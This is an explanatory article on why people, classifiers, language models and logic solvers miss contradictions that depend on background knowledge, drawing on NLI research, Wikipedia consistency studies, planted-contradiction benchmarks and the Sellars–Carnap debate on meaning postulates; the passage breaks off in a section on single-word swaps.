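# Why checkers miss contradictions that depend on background knowledge

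## What makes a contradiction depend on background knowledge?

Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Often the wording shows the conflict, as when one sentence denies the other. But many conflicts appear only when the reader adds a fact that neither sentence states, for example that two names belong to one person or that iron is solid at room temperature. Such a fact is a background premise, and a contradiction that depends on one is a knowledge-dependent contradiction. Computational linguists began working on ways to find contradictions in text in the early 2000s. More recently, researchers who evaluate AI models have looked for contradictions to find errors in answers that nobody can check directly.

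Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It’s a Contradiction—No, it’s Not*, explain the dependence with four sentences about Mozart. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna" conflict. "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" do not, although both pairs have the same subject and the same two cities. The birthplace pair conflicts because of three premises that most readers supply without noticing:

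- "Mozart" refers to the same person in both sentences (linguists call this co-reference).
- A person has only one birthplace. "Was born in" therefore expresses a functional relation, one that gives each subject exactly one value.
- Salzburg and Vienna are separate places, neither of which contains the other.

If any of these premises fails, the conflict disappears. "John Smith was born in 1997" and "John Smith was born in 1883" are compatible if there are two John Smiths. "Visited" is not functional, so both visits can have happened. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" agrees with "Mozart was born in Austria" because Salzburg is in Austria. The third premise has to mention containment because a rule based only on "one person, one value" would treat "Salzburg" and "Austria" as different values and raise a false alarm, flagging claims that are compatible.

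Ritter and colleagues put this into logical notation. T and H are the two claims, and K is the background set, here meaning all the background premises that a checker may use. (A checker is any person, classifier, language model or solver that decides whether claims contradict each other.) The sign ⊨ means "entails", and ¬ means "not". A contradiction depends on K when both of these lines hold:

T ⊭ ¬H and H ⊭ ¬T

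(K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H or (K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T

In the first line, neither claim alone rules out the other. In the second, one claim combined with K rules out the other. In classical logic the two halves of the second line are equivalent, since both mean that K, T and H can't all be true together. K must also be compatible with each claim separately, a condition the definition leaves unstated. If K already contained "Mozart was born in Salzburg, not Vienna", the Vienna claim would contradict K regardless of the other claim, and the checker would be checking facts rather than comparing claims.

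A checker that finds a conflict of this kind also can't conclude that one of the claims is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) separates contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but may both be false. The two claims about Mozart's birthplace are contraries, since both would be false if he had been born in Linz.

The boundary between K and knowledge of the language is partly a matter of convention. Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues, in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, compare a report that no civilians were killed in a bombing with a report that two civilians died in it. They argue that anyone who misses the conflict has not understood the sentences. But a reader who does not know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant understands the language well enough and lacks only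 a fact about botany. A program that works on logical formulas needs a written rule in both cases, one linking "died in" to "killed in" and one linking the two plant names. The term material incompatibility covers conflicts that rest on word meanings and conflicts that rest on facts about the world, but not conflicts of pure logical form.

### Strict and loose standards

Checkers with the same background knowledge can still disagree, because they may differ over how strong a conflict must be to count as a contradiction. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) describe a strict standard, under which two sentences are contradictory if no possible world makes both true. They judged this too narrow for practical use and chose a looser one, under which two sentences are contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. Their example is "Sally sold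 a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Each could have sold the other a boat, and no ordinary fact about boats or people rules this out, but most readers would still want to know which report was right.

De Marneffe's *Finding contradictions in text*, a single-author version of the work, includes her guidelines for human annotators, which assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, also used. One example of a contradiction pairs a text in which Shapour Bakhtiar and his secretary "were found with their throats cut in August 1991" with the claim that Bakhtiar died in 1989. It depends on the background premise that nobody would overlook the bodies of a man with a secretary for over eighteen months. This premise is only probable, but that is enough under the loose standard. Under the guidelines, two reports of bombings at Iraqi police stations, each with five dead, one in Mosul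 and one south of Baghdad, are not a contradiction because such attacks were frequent enough for both reports to be true.

The same guidelines contain an error that shows how a wrong premise can change the verdict. An annotator should be able to state a clear basis for each contradiction, and the model answer is roughly that the text has a group travelling west to Mosul, while the hypothesis has it coming from Syria, which is east of Mosul. Syria is actually west of Mosul, so the two passages do conflict. If Syria were east of Mosul, the passages would be consistent, because a group heading west to Mosul would have started in the east.

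Under the strict standard, an extra premise can create a contradiction but never remove one, while under the loose standard it can do either. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) still use the 2008 definition and give the pair "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday". The conflict disappears once we learn that Cassie buys the coffee for her coworkers. The researchers asked 13 language models to write such explanations for 195 pairs that a judge model, Gemma-4-31B-it, had labelled contradictory. Judged by the same model, the best performer, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded on about 63% of the pairs. Human annotators had already disagreed about these pairs, so the share would probably be lower for contradictions in general. Still, many "contradictions" in the standard test sets disappear when another fact is added.

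### Checkers and the sources of their premises

Most automatic checkers grew out of natural language inference, or NLI. In this task, the checker takes a text and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the text, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. When a checker misses a contradiction that depends on background knowledge, it usually labels the pair neutral.

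Trained classifiers learn their premises from labelled examples. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 sentence pairs from about 2,500 online workers. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions told them to use "only the caption and what you know about the world". For "Two dogs are running through a field", a definitely false caption was "The pets are sitting on a couch". Nobody writes down the premise that a dog cannot run and sit at once, so the classifier can learn it only from patterns in the labels, and overseers have no list where they could look it up or correct it. The classifier is also unlikely to learn facts that the workers did not know.

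The labels also depend on an assumption about co-reference. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" conflict only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues saw problems whether or not annotators assume a shared event. If annotators never assume one, almost only sweeping universal claims can conflict. If they always do, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Tying both sentences to a single photo removed most of the problem. A follow-up corpus included government documents and other abstract prose without photos, but *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports, with some surprise, that its annotators still agreed well. De Marneffe's guidelines tell annotators to treat compatible noun phrases as co-referent unless there is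 evidence against it. A classifier trained on such labels learns to make the same assumption, which suits two captions of one photo but can be wrong for sentences from unrelated documents.

Annotators do not fully agree on which pairs are contradictions, however. Chan and colleagues took their test pairs from a set in which 100 people had labelled each pair, and kept the 275 pairs for which "contradiction" was the most frequent label. No pair was labelled unanimously, and on average 62% of annotators chose "contradiction". Some of the others may have supplied a different premise, and some may have had a stricter idea of "contradiction", but the counts do not distinguish between these reasons.

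A prompted language model labels pairs by following the user's description of the labels and drawing on what it absorbed in training. Its background knowledge is far larger than a crowd worker's but just as hard to inspect, since a bare verdict does not show which premises the model used. Chan and colleagues tested the 13 models as NLI judges on pairs for which at least 80% of annotators had agreed. Accuracy ranged from 59% for the smallest model to 94% for Gemma-4-31B-it. These results cover all three labels on sentences that most people read alike, so they are poor evidence about contradictions that need specialist knowledge.

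Logic solvers, by contrast, use only premises that have been written down. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. A language model translates each step into a formula, and the solver Z3 tests whether the formulas already accepted entail the new step, contradict it or leave it open. If they leave it open, the language model proposes supporting premises from the source document or from common sense, and the checker keeps those that are consistent with what it has already accepted. Most of K is therefore written down. Co-reference, however, tends to be assumed during translation. Once two steps share the constant `charlie`, the solver cannot check whether they are about the same Charlie. Translation is also the method's weak point. De Marneffe described earlier solver-based systems as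 precise but with very poor recall (the share of real cases that a checker finds), because ordinary sentences are so often hard to translate into logic.

### Why overseers compare answers

In consistency-based oversight, an overseer who cannot tell whether a model's answer is right asks it related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The overseer can apply this rule without knowing Argentina's true chances, because it relies only on the background premise that a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament. A violation proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but does not show which. Fluri and colleagues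 mostly chose rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors that way. Missing a contradiction is serious in this setting because the check gives the overseer no reason to doubt either answer, and there is no answer key to catch the error later.

### Where a conflict gets lost

To catch a contradiction that depends on background knowledge, a checker has to consider the claims together, have the right premises and infer the conflict. It misses the contradiction if any of these steps fails, but the remedy for each failure is very different.

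A thousand answers form 499,500 pairs, so checkers usually compare only some of them. AuContraire, the program that Ritter and colleagues built, compares only statements that share a relation phrase and a subject name, so it would never compare "Mozart was born in Vienna" with "Salzburg was the composer's native city". De Marneffe and colleagues discard pairs that seem to describe different events, to avoid flagging the different diameters of Pluto's moon and Titan as a contradiction. On one development set, their filters raised precision, the share of flags that were correct, from 55% to 62%, while recall fell from 32.9% to 31.7%. That is a loss of roughly one of the set's eighty or so contradictions, which looks small, but somebody had already paired those sentences by hand. Comparing in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only among three or more statements. If town A lies west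 of B, B west of C, and C west of A, any two of the claims are compatible, but all three together conflict.

Models can miss most implicit conflicts even when their task is to look for them. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on conversations in which a user's new message conflicts implicitly with the earlier dialogue. When the models merely replied, they recognised the conflict in 19.79% of cases on average. When they had to classify the message instead, their average recall was 25.00%, and the best model reached 53.33%. The two tests score different behaviour, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much asking helps.

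A checker may miss a contradiction because it lacks a necessary premise. This can easily happen even in a program built to find contradictions, such as the solver of Feng and colleagues. In their worked example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the language model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. In 2023, Charlie is therefore at most 18. The paper says the step "Charlie is at most 15" would be inconsistent with that premise, but an age of 15 satisfies both upper limits. To get a contradiction, the solver also needs the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. Without this lower limit, the solver would report the false step as "ungrounded", meaning that it did not find sufficient support, which is a weaker warning than reporting a contradiction.

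Finally, a checker can have all the information it needs and still not draw the conclusion. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test with 380 sets of contradictory spatial relations between fictional places. The prompt showed the models all the relations at once and invited them either to infer how two objects lay relative to each other or to point out that the relations were inconsistent. Beyond the list, the task required only the ordinary meaning of the direction words. GPT-4o noticed the inconsistency in 15% of cases and Llama-3-8B in 9%. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 noticed it in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. These are older models, and the spread suggests that better reasoning makes this kind of miss much less common, though it does not by itself supply a fact that the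 checker lacks.

Published figures for "implicit" conflicts often combine those that need background knowledge with those that need several inferential steps. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls a conflict explicit if finding it takes at most one inferential step and implicit if it takes at least two steps across pieces of evidence. By that definition, a conflict can be implicit even if the text states every premise, and a conflict that takes one step to find is explicit even if that step requires an obscure background fact.

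## How common are such contradictions, and how many are caught?

In 2008, de Marneffe and colleagues published the first detailed count of contradictions by type, sorting them by the source of the conflict. They also recorded how many of each type their program found. Most of their pairs came from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, competitions in which programs judged whether a short text supported a one-sentence hypothesis. Because those pairs were designed to test inference, the researchers also collected 131 contradictions from Wikipedia, news articles and other documents. The first two columns of figures below give each type's share of the contradictions in the third challenge's development set (RTE3) and in this natural collection. The last two show how many the program found.

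| Type of contradiction | Share, RTE3 development set | Share, natural collection | Found, development set | Found, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym ("catalyst" / "deterrent") | 15.0% | 9.2% | 3 of 12 | 3 of 7 |
| Negation | 8.8% | 17.6% | 5 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Mismatched number or date | 8.8% | 29.0% | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Factive or modal wording ("had not managed to enter" / "entered") | 5.0% | 6.9% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 10 |
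| Structure ("Santer succeeded Delors" / "Delors succeeded Santer") | 16.3% | 3.1% | 6 of 13 | 4 of 19 |
| Lexical ("did nothing wrong" / "accuses") | 18.8% | 21.4% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 12 |
| World knowledge | 27.5% | 13.0% | 4 of 22 | 1 of 12 |

Contradictions that needed world knowledge were the most common type in the development set, but the program found only 4 of the 22 there and 1 of the 12 in the test set. For negation, it found 5 of 7 and 3 of 5. The gap between the two types is probably real, since the combined figures are 5 of 34 and 8 of 12, but the samples are too small to estimate either rate precisely. Finding one more in the test set would have doubled the recall for world knowledge from 8% to 17%. The researchers had also set the program to flag pairs cautiously because they expected real contradictions to be very rare in practice, which lowers recall for every type.

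The last row leaves out many contradictions that depend on a background premise, because each pair is listed under only one type. For example, a pair about the Channel Tunnel is listed under "structure". In the text the tunnel runs from England to France, and in the hypothesis it connects France and Japan. These conflict only because a tunnel connects just two places. De Marneffe and colleagues contrast this with a similarly structured pair in which an agency buys food stamps from the government and a government buys food. That pair doesn't conflict, because any number of parties can buy food. Many lexical conflicts are also borderline cases between language and fact. Adding the whole lexical row to the world-knowledge row would raise the share to 46% in the development set and 34% in the natural collection, so the estimate depends heavily on how the types are defined.

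Mismatched numbers are the most common contradictions in the natural collection. The researchers attribute this to reports changing as news develops, for example when a death toll rises. Another possible reason is that somebody had to notice each pair before it could enter the collection, and two different death tolls are much easier to notice than a conflict that depends on a fact about tunnels.

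### Which facts the checkers lacked

One contradiction that the 2008 program missed concerns a school's sports hall of fame. In the text, the hall has introduced its Class of 2005, with 10 members. The hypothesis is that the hall has ten members. Readers see the conflict because they know that a hall of fame periodically adds a new class and keeps the earlier ones. This hall had probably admitted members before 2005, so its total would be more than ten. The two sentences contain no words with opposite meanings, and their numbers match.

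LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, tried to list the facts that such judgments require. They started with the 600 pairs of the fifth RTE challenge and discarded those labelled "unknown" and those that a checker could settle mostly from grammar, synonyms or co-reference. One of the two researchers then spent over three months writing out the inferences for the remaining 108 pairs step by step. The inferences used 221 background statements, about two per pair, and five students sorted these into 20 categories.

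Geography was the largest category, with 16.5% of the statements. Functional relations, such as the rule that a person has only one father, made up 8.7%, so a checker supplied with all of them would still lack more than nine-tenths of the statements. Definitions made up 7.8%, and preconditions, which must hold before an event can happen, made up 7.1%. For example, a person who becomes a naturalised citizen of a country can't have been born there. Only about 40% of the statements were of kinds that existing databases already collected. These percentages cover both pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the text and pairs in which the two conflict, so they don't show which facts matter most for contradictions alone.

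Unlike the other categories, the one LoBue and Yates call "omniscience" is an assumption about the text. In their example, the text reports that a man named Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report. The hypothesis is that he is accused of robbery, and the official label is "contradiction". But a man can face all three charges, so the label is right only if the text mentions every charge against him. A checker that doesn't assume this would answer "neutral", which is hard to call a mistake.

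Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, worked through about 20 pairs from the same challenge. He picked them by hand, mostly because his own program, BLUE, had got them wrong, so they illustrate the problem without measuring its frequency. In one pair, the text is a report on new European price limits for mobile phones. The cap for a text message sent abroad will fall to 11 euro cents "from about 29 cents on average today". The hypothesis is that such a message cost 46 cents. To derive the conflict, a checker needs several premises:

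- A cap on a price is an upper limit, so a message costs no more than its cap.
- If a cap falls from 29 cents, it stood at 29 cents before.
- A message has one price, and 46 is more than 29.

The report does mention 46 cents, but as the price cap for a minute of outgoing calls. Every word of the hypothesis therefore occurs somewhere in the text, and BLUE classified the hypothesis as following from it. Even with all these premises, the conflict isn't quite certain, because if 29 cents is an average, some messages may have cost more.

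BLUE made the same mistake with a report of a space capsule carrying "a Russian cosmonaut, an American astronaut and U.S. billionaire tourist Charles Simonyi", accepting that Simonyi was a Russian cosmonaut. Clark points out that a reader must recognise this as a list of three people, although the same punctuation can also introduce several descriptions of one person. It helps to know that tourists and astronauts are usually different people, as are Russians and Americans. In both pairs, BLUE not only missed the contradiction but also reported the false claim as confirmed.

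### Contradictions in Wikipedia

The RTE pairs were already matched, but in a large body of text a checker must first find the second claim. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a program called CLAIRE to do this, which they describe in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. CLAIRE takes one fact from Wikipedia, searches the encyclopedia for passages that might conflict with it, judges the results and then searches again. It can request a summary that distinguishes people with the same name, or an explanation of a technical term. The underlying language model generates the explanations, so it supplies some of the background premises. Finally, CLAIRE gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

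Semnani and colleagues estimated how often this happens by drawing 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and human checks confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. They call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed conflicts among the other 656 facts. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any such misses.

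They also built a larger test set, WikiCollide. They took 10,000 passages from articles that Wikipedia's editors rate as especially important and used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, to split them into 89,300 facts. A simpler checker then searched for passages that conflicted with each fact and dropped the facts for which it found none, which left 1,880. Annotators removed the facts that GPT-4o had extracted badly, which left 955. They then read the evidence that CLAIRE had gathered on each one, along with an argument for each possible verdict, and judged 331 to be inconsistent.

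The researchers describe the filter as having high recall, but their own estimate suggests that it removed most of the conflicts before any person saw them, unless the important articles are several times more consistent than the rest of Wikipedia. If 3.3% of the 89,300 facts conflict with something in Wikipedia, that is about 2,900 facts, more than the total number that passed the filter. Even the bottom of the interval, 1.6%, implies about 1,400.

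CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1% on the test half of WikiCollide. AUROC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would give 50%. A system that retrieved passages once and judged them together reached 73.0%, and one that compared the fact with each passage separately reached 72.2%. All three ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. CLAIRE's accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) also imply that it caught about 86% of the inconsistent facts and that about 59% of its flags were correct. The 86% overstates how many it would catch in general, because the annotators had relied on CLAIRE's evidence and the filter had already removed conflicts that a simpler checker couldn't detect.

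More than half of the inconsistencies (54.7%) were numerical, and 23.0% of the total were numbers that differed by one unit. Direct logical conflicts made up 14.8%, differing definitions 10.6% and conflicts of time 7.9%. Only 2.7%, about nine facts, were labelled "indirect logical", meaning that a reader has to infer the conflict. Inconsistencies under the other labels may also need background knowledge to detect, because those labels describe what the claims disagree about, not how a reader would notice.

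One fact in WikiCollide gives the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Another article gives his date of birth as February 1902, which makes him 34 for most of that year. The conflict is labeled "clear numerical", but finding it requires a subtraction and the assumption that both articles are about the same Costa. It may also depend on wrongly assuming that the age is Costa's. The sentence comes from the article on Oscar Niemeyer, another architect, and begins "In 1936, at 29, Lúcio Costa was appointed", so the age may have been meant for Niemeyer.

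In another example, one article dates the earliest decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC, a second says the sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates the seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. The conflict is visible only once the tomb links the two dates. The annotators called this inconsistent, although 2690 BC is approximate and only ten years from the 28th century. Yet they excused a difference between $2 and $1.70 for the modern value of a 1904 subway fare, because the higher figure might be rounded. The total of 331 therefore also depends on how much imprecision the annotators allowed.

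### Contradictions that nobody flagged

No study can count contradictions that nobody noticed. A collection includes only the contradictions that a person or program has flagged, so it omits the kinds they tend to miss. If reviewers don't know that two drug names refer to the same substance, the test set they build will lack conflicts that depend on this fact, and a checker that doesn't know it either will still score well.

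Using experts as the first checkers doesn't remove the bias. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The most common are mismatches between a figure and the text or between parts of a figure, which an attentive reviewer can see on the page. The collection can't be used to estimate how many conflicts the reviewers missed because they lacked the relevant knowledge. Collections built from the warning tags that editors add to Wikipedia articles have the same problem, and Semnani and colleagues found that many of the tagged conflicts had since been resolved. They also tested how much experienced editors overlook. Eight editors found on average 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice.

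Automatic screening can hide even more. *Privacy Washing* (2026) describes a pilot search for contradictions within companies' privacy policies. An NLI classifier scored pairs of passages, and a panel of three language models judged them separately. The panel confirmed 126 contradictions, but the classifier had scored 112 of them below its threshold, many at exactly zero. If the panel had judged only the pairs the classifier flagged, it would have missed 89% of these contradictions, and the researchers would not have known.

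But the panel also missed contradictions, or at least applied different standards. The classifier flagged 71 pairs, and a human reviewer judged 45 of them to be real contradictions. The panel accepted only 14 of the 71, so it rejected at least 31 that the reviewer had accepted. One reviewer's judgments on an early version of the system aren't a reliable standard, but the disagreement is so large that a count from any one of these checkers would have been badly misleading. In principle, the overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many contradictions both missed, but only if the searches are independent and everything they find is real. Neither condition can be safely assumed here.

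Some researchers therefore report only what they can verify. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. It gives the number of inconsistencies reported, the number and proportion that people validated, and the cost per inconsistency. It does not give recall, because nobody knows how many inconsistencies the document contains.

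### Planting contradictions on purpose

Researchers can get around this problem by inserting contradictions themselves, so that they know how many there are to find. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *eTracer* because natural cases were too scarce. Their annotators compared 700 written answers with the source documents and found 4,565 sentence pairs in which the source supported the answer, but only 94 in which it contradicted it. The researchers added 1,205 explicit contradictions and 2,041 implicit ones, which take several steps of inference. On the test portion, GPT-4o found 48.6% of the contradicting pairs without examples and 65.0% with seven. In an experiment with 30 people, participants identified 27.9% of the contradictions when they had links to whole source documents and 51.9% when they had a tool that pointed to the contradicting sentences.

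Recent models can miss planted conflicts even when the background fact needed to spot them is trivial. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicts in legal review documents by changing a figure, such as a company's revenue, in some documents but not others. They then asked AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 to write a report on any warning signs. A single agent read both figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. The agent only had to know that both figures described the same quantity, so most of these misses had little to do with ignorance. When a lead agent divided the reading among several workers, the workers together read both figures more often (68.7%), but the share of conflicts flagged fell to 13.2%. The workers often left one of the figures out of their summaries.

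The share of contradictions caught can vary greatly with the documents and instructions. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions between distant sections of four long documents. In one contract, a clause sends all disputes to arbitration, while another gives a Tokyo court exclusive authority over disputes about termination. In a follow-up on two of the documents, Claude Opus 4.7 found the contradictions in 70 of 80 attempts when one agent had the whole document, but in 12 of 80 when five agents each had a part. Each set of 80 attempts covers eight contradictions, tried ten times each, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle other conflicts.

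Fukui also ran the models on copies without the planted contradictions, which let him count false alarms. When the work was divided, newer Anthropic models missed fewer contradictions than older ones but raised more false alarms on the clean copies. He attributes both changes to the newer models flagging more readily. Without the clean copies, the newer models would have just looked better at finding contradictions.

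Plausible changes can be harder to find than absurd ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model found 9 of 12 nonsensical insertions but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning had been reversed. These numbers are as small as those from 2008. A reversed statement may also contradict the surrounding text directly, in which case finding it requires no outside facts.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, planted conflicts that do depend on background knowledge. Their test set has 400 pairs of remarks by users of an AI assistant, in which the later remark makes the earlier one out of date without openly denying it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has just broken his leg. The paper's definition requires the later remark to rule out the earlier belief given world knowledge K, much like the logical definition of Ritter and colleagues.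 The researchers hid each pair in up to 150,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of unrelated conversation. The best model scored 55.2%, averaged over three tasks: recognising that the old belief no longer holds, rejecting a question that assumes it does, and giving advice that fits the new situation. This is not a detection rate, because a model could notice the broken leg and still lose points by planning a bicycle commute.

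Planting also leaves out conflicts that depend on facts unavailable to the people and models that write and edit them. Chao and colleagues used a language model to generate the pairs and another model call to screen them, and human experts then reviewed and edited the results. In one pair, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by the dry heat. To generate this conflict, the model needed information about where bark scorpions live, and the reviewers had to know this or look it up.

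## Why are conflicts of meaning and physical fact missed?

People see at once that a man with a broken leg can't cycle to work, as in the pair of remarks from Chao and colleagues. Language models are trained on far more text about fractures than any person has read, yet they still miss many such material incompatibilities, so missing knowledge probably isn't the only cause. A better explanation has to address how a checker infers the conflict from the words. Two philosophers gave opposing accounts of that step in the early 1950s.

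### Sellars and Carnap on inference

In *Inference and Meaning* (1953), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argues that "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" is a good inference as it stands. On the traditional view, it is valid only with an added premise, roughly "whenever it rains, the streets get wet". Sellars thought that a person who understands "raining" is prepared to draw such conclusions, and that the rules for drawing them are part of what the word means. He called them material rules of inference because they depend on the content of the sentences.

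One of his arguments concerns events that didn't happen. On a dry day, people still say that if it had rained, the streets would have been wet. A summary of what has happened on rainy days doesn't justify this, since it covers only those days, but a rule that allows people to infer wet streets from rain does. A defender of the traditional view can reply that the missing premise was a law of nature, which also covers cases that never occur.

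The logician Rudolf Carnap took the traditional side in *Meaning Postulates* (1952). He was working with formal languages, in which "bachelor" and "married" are just two letters, B and M. Logic allows the same person to be both B and M, so Carnap added a premise to the language:

∀x (B(x) → ¬M(x))

Given the "meaning postulate" that no bachelor is married, "If Jack is a bachelor, he is not married" follows by ordinary formal logic. Carnap held that when we choose such postulates, we are deciding how to use words, not discovering something about the world. Someone who has seen only black ravens must still decide whether being black is part of what he means by "raven". If it isn't, "all ravens are black" may be true, but it is not a meaning postulate.

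For Carnap, "Jack is a bachelor" and "Jack is married" conflict only when a third statement is added, while for Sellars they conflict on their own. Sellars also counted more as part of the meanings of words. He treated the step from rain to wet streets as a rule of language, whereas Carnap's 1952 postulates cover only what the person designing a language means by its terms. The definition by Ritter and colleagues follows Carnap, since it puts the extra facts in K, but Condoravdi and colleagues, with their two reports of civilian deaths, are closer to Sellars.

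Anyone building a checker has to choose between these approaches. A logic solver given the two claims about Jack and no postulate reports that they are consistent, which is correct for the formulas it received. Adding one postulate to K fixes this for every bachelor. A trained classifier works more as Sellars describes, because it goes directly from a pair of sentences to a label. It can catch conflicts that nobody thought to list, but when it misses one, its developers can only train it on more examples and test it again.

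Writing down every premise is also impossible in principle. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but insists that the rule for drawing the conclusion be added as another premise. It then asks for a rule to connect that premise to the others, and so on forever. Every checker therefore needs some rules that it simply applies. The few rules of formal logic may be enough, with everything about bachelors and rain left in K, so this doesn't show that Sellars was right.

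### Two conflicts written out

Even the claims about Jack need more than Carnap's postulate. To derive a contradiction from ordinary English sentences, a solver needs all of these premises:

- Both sentences are about the same Jack.
- They describe him at the same time, since a bachelor in 2010 may be married in 2020.
- "Bachelor" has its marital sense and doesn't mean someone with a bachelor's degree.
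- No bachelor in the marital sense is married.

Together with "Jack is a bachelor", these imply that Jack is not married, which denies the other claim.

For a physical conflict, take the claims "The sample is pure iron" and "The sample is liquid at 20 °C and normal pressure". The premises are:

- Both claims are about the same sample.
- At normal pressure, pure iron melts at about 1,538 °C.
- A pure metal more than a thousand degrees below its melting point is solid.
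- 20 °C is more than a thousand degrees below 1,538 °C.
- Whatever is solid is not liquid.

If the sample is iron, it must therefore be solid, not liquid. The rule about solids specifies a thousand degrees because the simpler rule, "below its melting point, a substance is solid", has exceptions. Clean water can stay liquid several degrees below 0 °C if nothing triggers freezing, so a solver with the simpler rule would wrongly report a contradiction for liquid water at −5 °C.

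Replacing one word in the iron claim can change the correct verdict. Mercury melts at about −39 °C, so a mercury sample can be liquid at 20 °C. Gallium melts just below 30 °C but often stays liquid when cooled to room temperature, so a gallium sample might be liquid too. The three pairs have the same grammar, and a checker that has learned only that metals are usually solid will get at least the mercury pair wrong.

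That solids aren't liquids seems to be a matter of meaning, while the melting point of iron is a measurement. The conflict between the iron claims depends on both kinds of premise, so the claims meet the strict standard of contradiction only if every possible world must have our physics.

Carnap later proposed a way to separate premises about meaning from premises about fact, which Wolfgang Schwarz explains using beliefs about water. Applied to iron, the method starts with everything we believe about the metal, for example that it rusts in damp air and melts at 1,538 °C. The factual part replaces the name with a variable, giving "there is something that rusts in damp air and melts at 1,538 °C". The part about meaning adds only that if there is such a thing, it is iron. The melting point is in the factual part, so the meaning of "iron" alone can't produce the conflict. For "bachelor", the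 factual part is only that there is such a property as being an unmarried man. That is trivially true, so no discovery about the world could remove the conflict.

Other philosophers, most famously W. V. Quine, doubted that the line between meaning and fact could be drawn at all. In a blog post on Carnap's postulates, Speranza (2010) recommends Paul Grice and Peter Strawson's reply to Quine, *In Defense of a Dogma*. The paper compares two claims about a neighbour's three-year-old: that the child understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, and that the child is an adult. We understand the first claim but refuse to believe it, whereas the second makes us wonder what the speaker means by "adult". This difference is useful when reviewing a checker's flags. If a checker flags a married bachelor, it has usually misread a word, but if it flags liquid iron at room temperature, somebody more likely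 has a fact wrong.

### Swapping one word

By 2018, the best NLI classifiers correctly labelled almost nine in ten sentence pairs in the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner and colleagues (2018) tested whether these classifiers could detect when words exclude each other. They took sentences from the caption corpus and replaced a single word or short phrase in each. In one pair, a man holds a saxophone in the first sentence and an electric guitar in the second. Most replacements were incompatible with the original, and some were synonyms. The researchers used only words that had appeared in the classifiers' training data, so the new test was meant to be easier than the old one.

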